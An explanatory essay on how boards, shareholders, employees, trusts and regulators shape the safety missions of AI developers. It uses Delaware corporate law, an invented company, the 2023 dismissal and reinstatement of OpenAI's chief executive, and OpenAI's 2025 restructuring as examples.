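# How employees, boards and internal coalitions influence an AI developer's safety mission

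## Who decides what an AI company is for

Frontier AI developers train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Some of them have a mission, a purpose beyond profit stated in the company's charter or in public statements. Anthropic's is to develop safe AI systems "for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to DT Next's *Corporate experiment*, a report on the company's 2026 stock-market listing. Safety work can delay or stop a product, and training new models takes more money than founders have. Funders, board members and the people who build the models may therefore eventually disagree about what the mission requires.

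Company law determines who has the right to decide in such a disagreement. Delaware law matters most because OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies. The outcome in practice also depends on who knows enough to decide and who can afford to leave.

### Shareholders, directors and executives

Shareholders own the company but do not run it. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, a board of directors manages the business or directs the people who do, unless the charter (the founding document filed with the state) provides otherwise. The board normally chooses the executives, including the chief executive, and can dismiss them. Most board decisions need only a majority vote of the directors present at a meeting, as long as a majority of all directors attends.

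Shareholders influence a company mainly by electing its directors. Under the default rules in the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter, they vote every year, with one vote per share, and elect directors by plurality, meaning that the candidates with the most votes fill the seats. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 216* points out that a director can therefore win without a majority. An unopposed candidate needs only one vote. Some boards address this by having directors sign resignations in advance, which take effect if they don't receive a set share of the vote.

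Holders of a majority of the votes can also remove a director between elections, with or without cause. Two exceptions matter for AI companies. If the charter gives one class of shares its own directors, only that class can remove them without cause. If the charter staggers the board, so that only about a third of the seats are up for election each year, shareholders can remove directors only for cause unless the charter provides otherwise. On a board of seven, split into groups of two, two and three, someone who buys a majority of the votes needs two annual meetings to fill four seats.

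Apart from elections, shareholders vote on a short list of fundamental changes, including changes to the company's purpose. The Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* subchapter requires the board to first propose the new wording and declare it advisable. Holders of a majority of all outstanding voting stock must then approve it. Founders who want a purpose to last can write a higher threshold into the charter, such as two-thirds, and removing that threshold then requires the same two-thirds vote.

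### An invented company with seven board seats

An invented developer, Marram, has 100 million shares in two classes. Investors and employees hold 90 million Class A shares with one vote each, and the founders hold 10 million Class B shares with ten votes each. Class B shares are called supervoting shares because they carry far more votes than their economic value would give them. The Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* subchapter permits this by letting each class have full, limited or no voting powers. The founders own 10% of Marram, but their voting power, meaning their share of the votes, is 52.6% (100 million of 190 million).

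Marram's board has seven seats. Class A holders elect three directors on their own, and all shares vote together on the other four.

The founders nominate four people for the board's four common seats, and each nominee gets 100 million votes. Even if every Class A holder backs a rival slate, each rival gets only 90 million, so the founders fill all four seats and control the board. A charter clause requiring cumulative voting, which Delaware allows but does not require, would have given Class A control instead. Under cumulative voting, holders get one vote per seat for each vote they have and may concentrate them on a few candidates. Class A would then have 360 million votes to cast for the common seats, and the founders 400 million. Class A could give two candidates 180 million each. If the founders split their votes among three candidates, each would get about 133 million, too few to beat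 either of Class A's. Each side would win two common seats, leaving Class A holders with five of the seven directors.

A larger rival offers to buy Marram. Under the Delaware Code's *Merger, Consolidation or Conversion* subchapter, the board must approve the merger agreement before it goes to shareholders. The founders' four directors outvote the three Class A directors, who oppose the deal. The deal then needs a majority of all outstanding votes, which the founders hold on their own. The other shareholders own nine-tenths of the company, but they cannot stop the sale, and they could not force one if the founders refused. If Marram were the buyer, its shareholders might not get a vote at all, because a company that survives a merger can skip the vote if its charter and existing shares stay the same and the new stock it issues amounts to no more than 20% of its common shares.

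*Releasing a risky product.* Marram's chief executive wants to release a new model, but the safety team believes the tests for misuse in hacking are incomplete. Under the statute, shareholders elect directors and vote on mergers and charter amendments, but a product release is part of the ordinary business that the board directs. Investors who dislike the plan can complain, sell their shares, or vote against directors at the next annual meeting, but by then the model will have been in use for months.

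If the board votes on the release, the founders' directors win four to three, provided all four attend. Four directors make a quorum, and three votes are enough at a meeting of four, so the three Class A directors could block the release if only one of the founders' directors attended. The board probably won't vote, though, because it has left releases to the chief executive, and it is told about this one in a slide.

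### Formal authority and real authority

Marram's board had the right to stop the release but played no part in it. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) built a theory around this distinction in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They define formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over what happens, whoever has the right.

In their model a principal (a board, say) has the right to choose among projects, and an agent (a chief executive) recommends one. Each puts effort into finding out which projects are any good. The principal succeeds with probability *E* and the agent with probability *e*. An informed principal picks her own favourite. An uninformed one approves whatever the agent recommends, because a blind choice would probably be worse. Her expected payoff is

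*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − the cost of her effort,

where *B* is the value to her of her best project and *α*, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that value she can expect from the agent's favourite. The agent has real authority whenever he is informed and she is not, which happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

Suppose Marram's directors investigate enough to form their own view of 30% of proposed releases, while the chief executive is well informed about 90%. The board then in effect decides 30% of releases, and the chief executive decides nine-tenths of the rest, or 63% of the total. The remaining 7% do not go ahead because nobody knows enough to recommend them.

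Control can shift towards the agent without any change in legal rights. A principal with too many matters to supervise looks less closely at each, and when there are several principals, each may leave the checking to the others. Urgency has the same effect. If a product has a short life, every week of checking means a week of lost sales, so the principal checks briefly or not at all. This applies fairly well to AI models, which rivals tend to overtake within months.

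Aghion and Tirole also describe an arrangement in which the agent goes ahead without permission and the principal can stop him afterwards, but only at some loss to herself. She then steps in only if letting the project continue would be worse for her than that loss. A board that reviews models after launch is in this position. Withdrawing a model would disappoint customers, and it is hardly possible if the company has published the model's weights, the files needed to run it.

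The theory predicts that when owners and staff disagree about safety, the owners will overrule the staff on questions the owners understand and approve whatever the staff propose on the rest. At an AI developer, safety researchers would therefore have a good deal of influence over how to test a model and much less over the launch date. Under the theory, a subordinate also shares what he knows only if he expects to do better under a well-informed boss than if left alone. The further apart their aims are, the less the boss learns.

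That last prediction may be unreliable, because the agent in the model cares about perks and career, while a researcher who thinks a release could get people killed may well object even knowing that he will lose. Aghion and Tirole also concede that systematic evidence on real authority is hard to find, since an agent who expects a refusal may never make the proposal, and nobody can count proposals that were never made.

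### Exit and voice

The basic version of the model has no role for quitting, because the boss's choice never leaves the subordinate worse off than if nothing had happened. Quitting becomes relevant once her choice can leave him much worse off, as it can for an employee who believes his own work is dangerous. The standard account of his options comes from *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), in which the economist Albert Hirschman argued that members of a declining organisation can either leave, which he called exit, or try to change it from inside, which he called voice. Shareholders exit by selling and use voice by voting or lobbying the board, while employees exit by resigning and use voice by objecting. Loyalty, in Hirschman's sense, holds people back from leaving and so gives voice more time.

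When employees can leave easily, a company can lose internal criticism, because those who care most about quality tend to leave first and are often the ones who would have argued best. A safety researcher with offers from three rivals gives up little by resigning, but her company then has one fewer person to object next time. A *threat* to leave can strengthen an objection, however, if the company believes the threat and needs the people making it. The outcome of a safety dispute between staff and owners should therefore depend heavily on who is hard to replace. Twenty safety researchers may change very little by walking out if the company can ship the product without them, while directors with full formal authority may give way if the engineers who train the models threaten to go. Investors are in a similar position, since founders with a majority of the votes can ignore them until the company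 needs more money.

### Three ways to bind a company to a purpose

All this leaves a purpose rather exposed. Lawyers have three main devices for protecting one, and companies often combine them.

Under *nonprofit control*, a version of which OpenAI uses, a charity appoints the directors of the business and can remove them. The charity has no shareholders, so investors in the business cannot vote out the charity's board. But the protection depends on the people on that board. Under the Delaware Code, a majority of a nonprofit corporation's governing body can rewrite its charter unless the charter reserves a say for its members. The main outside check is the state attorney general, who polices the use of charitable assets.

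In Delaware, a *public benefit corporation*, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose charter must name at least one specific public benefit. Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance that benefit with the shareholders' financial interests and the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. A director meets this duty if her decision is informed, free of personal conflict, and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A board could pass this test whether it holds a model back for six months or releases it tomorrow to keep up with a rival, so the duty protects directors who choose safety over money but does little to compel others to do the same.

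Under Section 367, only shareholders who own, alone or together, at least 2% of the outstanding shares can sue over a failure to balance. If the company trades on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of stock, whichever is less. In an unlisted company worth $50 billion, with a single class of shares, 2% is a $1 billion stake. After a listing, ten engineers with $200,000 of stock each would qualify. The section does not distinguish employees from other shareholders, but plaintiffs must own the shares on the day they file, so unexercised options do not count. Court orders are a more realistic remedy than damages. Even a successful suit would seldom cost a director money because, unless the charter provides otherwise, a failure to balance by a director with no conflict of interest does not count as bad faith or disloyalty.

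The public cannot bring such a suit. Under Section 365, directors owe no duty to people merely because they have an interest in the public benefit or are affected by the company's conduct. Someone harmed by an AI model may have a claim under other laws, such as product liability, but cannot sue to make the directors honour the mission. The company must report to its shareholders every two years on how well it has promoted the benefit, but it need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it. The PBC subchapter sets no special majority for giving up PBC status, so the company can do so through an ordinary charter amendment, which needs a board proposal and approval by a majority of the voting stock.

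Special shares and trusts change who elects the board. The Delaware Code lets a charter give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, and give some directors more votes than others. At Marram, the Class A holders elect three directors this way. Founders can create such a class for themselves or give it to a trust whose trustees have no money in the company.

Suppose Marram's founders swap their supervoting shares for ordinary ones, and a trust receives a single special share whose only power is to elect four of the seven directors. The trust now has the final say over the risky release, but only through the board. It cannot halt the launch or dismiss the chief executive itself, but it can elect directors who will and replace them if they don't. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the company's investors, also works through the board and has no direct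 power to fire the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* At Marram, the directors elected by the trust can refuse to put the merger forward, but if they approve it, the ordinary shareholders have the last vote.

The trust can also veto any charter amendment that would weaken its share, because a class must consent to changes that harm its own rights. But a merger can also rewrite the charter, and Delaware Code section 251 requires only one overall majority to approve a merger, with no separate vote for the class that loses out. Careful drafters close this gap.

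### Should investors have the last word?

The argument for investor control starts from accountability. Marram's founders cast most of the votes and bear a tenth of the losses from their own mistakes. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds, has long criticised founders' votes that are out of proportion to their financial stakes, as DT Next reports. Regular elections help as well: large American companies have mostly moved to electing every director each year, which makes them more responsive to shareholders, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

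Founders who insulate themselves from investors in the name of safety have usually appointed themselves to protect it, and they may be wrong about safety or stop caring about it. Investors are sometimes more cautious than founders. Meta, where the founder holds most of the votes, resisted shareholder activists on children's safety for years, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

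A further argument, that investors will not provide vast sums without a say in how the company spends them, looks weaker, at least for a company in demand. DT Next expected Anthropic to sell about $65 billion of shares even though its seven co-founders would hold 50.1% of the voting control. Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at Anthropic, took many calls from investment managers before the listing, and few of their questions were about governance. This is only one person's experience, but it does not suggest that buyers were refusing to invest without votes.

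The argument for insulating the board from shareholders is about who bears the risk. Shareholders collect the profit if a dangerous model sells well, but if it causes a disaster, much of the harm falls on people who own no shares and, as the PBC rules show, cannot sue to enforce the mission. Profit-seeking shareholders have good reason to punish a board that delays a lucrative model for safety's sake, and if they can replace the directors next spring, the directors will have that in mind. Anthropic's share prospectus makes this case. According to The Straits Times, it calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and warns that the structure could lead to decisions against investors' financial interests, even in the long term. The founders are not neutral judges of their own fitness, though the warning is candid.

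On balance, the case for insulation seems to be a strong reason to keep short-term investors away from release decisions, but a weak reason to trust any particular group of insiders with them. Trustees who own no stock have no profits to protect, but they may also monitor the company less closely. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal with less at stake puts less effort into finding out what is going on and approves more of what the executives propose. Trustees who care a great deal about the mission may stay informed anyway. If they don't, the chief executive will effectively control the company despite the trustees' formal authority.

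## When a board dismisses the chief executive: OpenAI in November 2023

Unlike Marram's trust, OpenAI's directors could dismiss the chief executive themselves. On Friday 17 November 2023 they dismissed Sam Altman, who had led the company when it launched ChatGPT a year earlier, and removed him from the board. By late Tuesday he had a deal to return, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving. Executives, staff and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had refused to go along with the dismissal, though no court or shareholder vote had overturned it.

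Much of the detail came out in spring 2026, at the trial of OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, so the verdict does not settle whose account of the dismissal was right.

### Four votes out of six

The directors ran OpenAI, Inc., a charity. When OpenAI (2023) announced Altman's departure, it described the charity as the governing body for all its activities. OpenAI had warned investors in the business in a 2018 term sheet that the directors' legal duties were only to the charity and that the charity's mission came before profit (summarised in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*, 2026).

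In November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, its president Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Three more directors had left earlier in the year. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, but was waiting until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. The departures made the dismissal possible, because Sutskever and the three outsiders had four votes, which was a majority of six but would have been one short on a board of nine.

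Much of their evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. In September 2022 she had written a list of complaints about "constant panic" and shifting priorities, and had apparently given it to Altman directly (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*). Isaac (2024) reported that she took concerns about his leadership to the board in the weeks before the dismissal. She also gave Sutskever screenshots. When the outside directors asked Sutskever for supporting material, he put together a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it only to the three outside directors, by disappearing email, because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he heard about them. He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

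The memo was long but weakly supported. Sutskever conceded in his deposition that most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. One section accused Altman of lying to her about the views of Jason Kwon, a senior colleague, on sending a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, to the company's deployment safety board. Sutskever had not asked Kwon, and he did not know whether the model had gone through that review or whether Altman had opposed it. He had suggested in the memo that the directors might talk to several other people, but he could not recall them discussing this.

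The directors did have other grounds. Toner testified that a pattern of dishonesty, rather than any one act, had led to the dismissal, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (2026). She had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter, and was unsurprised because she was used to the board knowing little. Murati also stood by her account, saying in recorded testimony that Altman told one person one thing and another "completely the opposite" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). The problem was probably real, but the directors had not investigated it well enough to persuade anyone who started out on Altman's side.

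### From Friday to Tuesday

The four directors signed the dismissal on Thursday 16 November, and late that night they told Murati that she would be interim chief executive. She called Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, 10 to 15 minutes before the board spoke to Altman on Friday. In an email that weekend, which *Why Sam Altman was fired* reproduces, Scott wrote that neither of them had heard about the dismissal before her call. At noon Sutskever told Altman on a video call that he had been dismissed. BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported that Altman soon lost access to his email and company devices.

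The board said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job. They invoked the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence, or AGI) benefits all humanity, and said that new leadership was necessary, as quoted in IT World Canada's *Altman out at OpenAI; Murati appointed interim CEO*. They gave no example of what he had concealed.

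The directors had removed Brockman from the board but hoped to keep him as an employee. He resigned that afternoon. Researchers told him and Altman that they would leave too, according to Scott. By that night three more people had left, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023). Microsoft at first supported the new arrangement. It said it remained committed to "Mira and their team", O'Brien (2023) reported.

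Over the weekend the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, a rival that former OpenAI staff had founded. Under the proposal, Anthropic's leaders would have taken charge of OpenAI. Sutskever did not know which side had approached the other first. He remembered a call on which Anthropic's Dario and Daniela Amodei expressed excitement but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once.

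Investors were pressing for Altman's return, Mollman (2023) reported. On Sunday he and Brockman were at OpenAI's offices, where executives including Murati urged the board to take both men back, according to Fortune (2023). The directors instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. In a statement that day they called their decision "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI".

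Field describes 78 text messages that Altman and Murati exchanged between Sunday evening and Monday morning. D'Angelo was looking for a compromise, but Altman and Nadella had rejected his proposal. Murati confirmed to Altman that D'Angelo knew she had rehired him. At about 2.30 on Monday morning she told Altman that things were going "very bad". She said the directors had taken her through all their reasons and were convinced that Altman could not be chief executive.

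Later that morning, at least according to *OpenAI implosion provides high drama* (Meyer, 2023), Altman and Brockman were working for Microsoft and Nadella had offered jobs to everyone else at OpenAI. Staff were signing a letter in which they threatened to move to Microsoft too unless the board resigned and reinstated both men. Murati signed first, and Sutskever soon added his name.

Published counts of the signatures differ mainly because employees were still signing the letter when the first counts were reported. Press reports gave about 500 signatures on the morning of Monday 20 November and more than 700 later that day. The final count is usually given as about 745 out of about 770 employees. Field, writing in 2026, gives "more than 750" and dates this only as "within days". By the later Monday count, at least nine in ten employees had signed.

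Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman's return. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined the board. D'Angelo kept his seat, while Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left.

### Why the directors gave way

The board's vote count did not force this outcome, because four directors were left after Altman and Brockman had gone, and the three outsiders could still outvote Sutskever after he changed sides. The outsiders kept their legal right to decide almost to the end, but they lost any prospect of having a working company to govern.

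The directors' silence about their reasons did a good deal of damage. Nadella was still complaining in 2026 that he "never got clarity" about Altman's alleged lack of candour, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Even Shear, the replacement the directors had chosen, threatened to resign unless they gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Employees who heard only a vague accusation had little reason to believe four directors over a chief executive they knew.

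Murati's behaviour suggests, though, that a fuller explanation might not have been enough. She had supplied many of the complaints and heard the board's whole case on Sunday night, but she still wanted Altman back. She objected to the process, which she thought nobody could trust. The board would also have found it awkward to publish the evidence while its main source was publicly siding with Altman. Toner testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her conversations with the directors had contributed to their decision.

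Failing to secure the support of Murati and the senior researchers with her looks like the board's most serious mistake. According to Toner, Murati would not stay on as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, and did not grasp that her own support would legitimise it. "She didn't realize that she was the wind," Toner said. Toner was on the losing side, and her account is a little unfair to Murati, who had about half a day's notice and no part in planning the announcement. But it does identify the difficulty, which was that the board had appointed Murati to reassure the staff without first finding out whether she would. Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority fits the case closely, except that the directors lacked more than information. Even after making an informed decision, they depended on subordinates to carry it out.

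Employees began threatening to leave before Microsoft had offered anyone a job, so the offer cannot explain the initial revolt. Researchers were telling Altman on Friday afternoon that they would resign, and a few did so that night, when Microsoft was still publicly committed to Murati. The offer probably explains much of the letter's force, because signatories could name a place where they would all work together under the same leaders. Without it, several hundred people would have had to find jobs separately, and the board might have waited for some to change their minds.

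According to California Insider, Nadella testified that he made the offer to stop OpenAI, and with it Microsoft's investment, from imploding. Musk's lawyers alleged that Microsoft had helped engineer a "coup" to seize the board. Scott's email is evidence against the idea that Microsoft planned the crisis, since he and Nadella had only minutes of warning. Microsoft clearly took sides once the crisis began, but OpenAI's executives encouraged it to. Murati sent most of the text messages between her and Nadella, and on Monday she asked him for a public statement of support so that researchers would not leave to work for Demis Hassabis at Google DeepMind or for Musk.

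OpenAI was then arranging for employees to sell some of their shares to investors, at a price that, according to press reports, valued the company at about $86 billion. A collapse would have endangered the sale, and Altman's return was the most likely way to save it, so staff had an obvious financial reason to sign the letter. It is very hard to tell how many signed for that reason, because employees worried about the mission would have signed the same letter. Scott also promised publicly that Microsoft would match the pay of anyone who came over, which reduced what employees stood to lose by leaving. The best direct testimony comes from Sutskever, who was not a typical shareholder. When Musk's lawyer asked whether he had feared for his equity that Saturday, he said he had not.

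Of the plausible explanations, the share sale has the least evidence. The loss of the executives came first and probably mattered most. The board's silence made that loss worse, and Microsoft then made it very hard for the board to hold out.

### How Sutskever's coalition came apart

Sutskever had waited a year for the votes, but he seems to have given little thought to what would happen next. He testified that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way". Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he then avoided the internet for most of the weekend and did not know at first about Microsoft's plan to hire the staff. By Monday he had said that he "deeply regrets" his actions and was threatening to leave (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023).

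Sutskever's alliance with the outside directors was weak from the start. A few weeks earlier, Toner had published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as he remembered it, praised Anthropic. He thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, discussed her possible departure with Altman, and at one point supported it. He had not met Toner or McCauley often in 2023. The four directors shared a judgement about Altman but had not agreed on how much damage to OpenAI they would accept to remove him.

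This disagreement came into the open after the dismissal. OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent. Her position is defensible in principle, because a charity whose purpose is that AGI benefits humanity has no duty to preserve any particular business, and might do best to close one that had become dangerous. Sutskever accepted that extreme circumstances could justify such a choice, but thought that the actual circumstances "definitely" did not. He was also "very unhappy" about merging with Anthropic, while the other directors were, by his account, a lot more supportive. Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* reports that in court he described his later call for Altman's reinstatement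 as a "Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt.

Scott gave a less flattering explanation in his email to colleagues. He said that Sutskever resented the promotion of Pachocki, who had once worked for him and had overtaken him in research, and that Sutskever's researchers were competing with the product teams for computing power. Scott was a partner of Altman's, wrote during the dispute, and offered no direct evidence of Sutskever's state of mind. But the memo includes a complaint that Altman had set Pachocki against Sutskever, so a personal grievance may well have been one of Sutskever's motives. Mixed motives did less damage to the coalition than the lack of a plan. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

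### The outside review

As part of the settlement, a committee of Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI published a short summary of the findings. The lawyers concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. They attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They also criticised the directors for acting too quickly and for failing to warn important partners, investigate fully or let Altman respond.

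These criticisms of the process agree with what Sutskever later said under oath. The finding about safety is not clear-cut. Murati testified that her own concerns were "completely management related", but according to Field, some of the directors' concerns were about whether Altman had told them the truth about safety procedures and product releases. A board that cannot rely on its chief executive's reports cannot supervise safety, even when no particular product has alarmed it.

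OpenAI did not publish the full findings or the evidence behind them, so outsiders could not see which allegations the lawyers had checked and which they believed. Robertson and colleagues reported that Shivon Zilis, who had left the board before the dismissal, testified that this troubled her "more than anything else" about the aftermath, because she thought the company had not told the public what really happened. Zilis is close to Musk and testified at the trial of his suit, so she is not a neutral witness, but she was right that the public did not get a full account. Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, though he said he was too removed from the review to judge its integrity.

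### What were the staff defending?

Only the directors had a legal duty to the mission, but the employees also appealed to it, writing in their letter that the board's process had "undermined our mission and company". Their claim is credible. The directors had dismissed a chief executive on partly second-hand evidence, without a succession plan that lasted the weekend, and had then considered handing the company to a competitor. Murati testified that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". If it had, most of its researchers would have moved to Microsoft, which has ordinary shareholders and is not controlled by a charity. It is hard to see how that would have served humanity better than OpenAI under Altman.

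The less generous reading is that staff were protecting their leader and their equity from the board, whose job was to ignore both. Very few of them could have seen the memo when they signed, so their signatures are not evidence that its accusations were false. Some of those accusations have held up fairly well. At the trial, Musk's lawyer named four witnesses, Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley, who had testified that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them, according to The Mendocino Voice. Altman replied that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

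The charge that the board was careless seems well founded, and it justifies much of the employees' anger, but not quite their demand for Altman's immediate reinstatement. People worried mainly about a reckless process could have demanded an independent inquiry first, with his return depending on the result. Instead, the inquiry took place under new directors, after he was back in charge. By Monday, the feared collapse was largely the one the signatories themselves were threatening to cause, which weakens the usual defence that only Altman's return could have prevented it.

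## How OpenAI's nonprofit kept a say over the business

OpenAI's board changed members but kept its powers when Altman returned in 2023. A charity still governed the business, and its directors could have dismissed him again. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end that arrangement. It completed a quite different plan in October 2025, under which the charity stopped managing the business directly but kept the right to appoint the company's directors and to stop a release on safety grounds.

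### The plan to end nonprofit control

OpenAI began as a charity in 2015 and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. This "capped-profit" company limited investors' returns to a fixed multiple of what they put in, and the charity had a right to everything above the caps. Verfassungsblog (2026), a legal commentary site, puts the limit at 100 times the investment and calls it generous.

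The December 2024 plan called for a new public benefit corporation to "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The charity would have hired its own staff and paid for work in health care, education and science. It would have owned a minority stake, reportedly worth about $30 billion, with no more control than any other minority shareholder. The company's directors would have had to balance its public benefit against shareholders' financial interests, so the charity's mission would no longer have come first. The table draws on a comparison in *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that opposed the plan.

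| | Capped-profit company, 2019–2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Manages the business | A minority shareholder's votes | Appoints the directors and can veto on safety |
| Priority of the mission | Comes before profit | Balanced against profit at best | Comes first on safety and security only |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2%, by press reports, plus profits above the caps | About $30 billion, by press reports | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares later |
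| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No special right | No special right |

### What the opponents asked for

Few of the plan's opponents had the right to sue OpenAI over it. The charity's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", and under Delaware law the state's attorney general represents them, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Attorney General Kathy Jennings had opened a review on 9 October 2024, when news of the conversion first came out. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had authority over the charity's assets in his state. Most of the lobbying therefore targeted these two officials.

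Former employees appealed to both the court and the attorneys general. In April 2025, twelve of them filed an amicus brief in Musk's lawsuit, arguing that nonprofit control was essential to the mission and that OpenAI had used it to recruit staff. Others joined Not For Private Gain, whose members include Page Hedley, an OpenAI employee in 2017 and 2018. The same month, the group sent both attorneys general *An Open Letter* opposing the restructuring. *An Open Letter* points out that OpenAI's legal purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, which is different from building it. It argues that control over how AGI is developed is so important to that purpose that the directors would breach their duty by giving it up. On this reasoning, even a fair price would not have been enough.

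A coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Attorney General Bonta on 9 April 2025. OpenAI (2025) replied to him in May that its charitable mission "has remained its North Star". Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, later asked the attorneys general to reject a plan to give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake. It argued in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that OpenAI had clearly been functioning as a for-profit since at least November 2023, whatever its legal form.

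Musk asked a federal court to block the conversion. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected several of his claims, including one that OpenAI's directors had a financial interest in the deal they were approving. Fortune (2025) reported that she rejected this claim because neither Musk, a co-founder, nor his fellow plaintiff Shivon Zilis, a former director, was still involved in OpenAI. Other outsiders therefore had little hope of bringing such a claim.

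On 5 May 2025, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business. The subsidiary would still become a public benefit corporation and lose its profit caps. The office of Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, credits the change to "engagement and prompting" by her and California's attorney general. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, also acknowledged changing the plan in discussions with both states, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

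The former employees' contribution is hard to judge, because Jennings had started her review six months before they wrote to her. But their later objections match what the attorneys general later demanded. In a second letter, Not For Private Gain warned that the new company's directors would have no overriding duty to the mission unless the company's charter imposed one. In October the attorneys general insisted on such a clause, though only for safety and security.

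The attorneys general had wanted priority for the safety mission, continued nonprofit control, and fair treatment of the charity in money and access to technology. They obtained 20 commitments and in return agreed not to object. Not For Private Gain got part of what it wanted, but its members regretted that the mission would not come first in decisions such as lobbying, and that the charity had lost its right to govern AGI. Public Citizen had asked for a rejection and did not get one, although the charity received a bigger stake than the one Public Citizen had opposed. Musk did not win an injunction, but by then OpenAI had dropped much of what he was trying to stop.

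### Who controls the company now

The charity is now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is called OpenAI Group PBC. When the deal closed on 28 October 2025, the Foundation owned 26% of the business, Microsoft owned roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors owned 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation's share has probably shrunk since. Not For Private Gain (2026) calculated that it would have fallen to 22.3%, worth about $190 billion, if OpenAI issued new shares for all of the $122 billion it raised in March 2026.

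The Foundation controls board seats through a separate class of stock, Class N, rather than through these stakes. Class N works much like the special share that Marram gave its trust. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a signed agreement with OpenAI, the Foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.

Shareholders can remove directors too. Not For Private Gain reads the company's charter as requiring a two-thirds vote and barring shareholders other than the Foundation from removing more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each ordinary share has one vote, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes in October 2025 would have taken nine-tenths of the remaining shares, which was impossible without Microsoft. Shareholders can therefore punish a director they consider too devoted to the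 mission, but the Foundation chooses the replacement.

The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or weaken the Class N shares. The agreement covers changes made "by way of merger or otherwise", which closes the loophole that would have let a merger strip Marram's trust of its powers. The Foundation's board could still give up the shares. It must tell Bonta at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control or a material cut in Class N rights, which gives him time to go to court but not a veto.

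By September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation had eleven directors, nine of whom also sat on the company's board. The exceptions were Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance", but it also means that most of the directors who supervise the company's board are members of it. Directors with seats on both boards must take annual training in their separate duties from outside lawyers and the company's own chief compliance officer. KPBS (2025) reported that OpenAI did not reply when the news organisation CalMatters asked what other safeguards would preserve the Foundation's independence.

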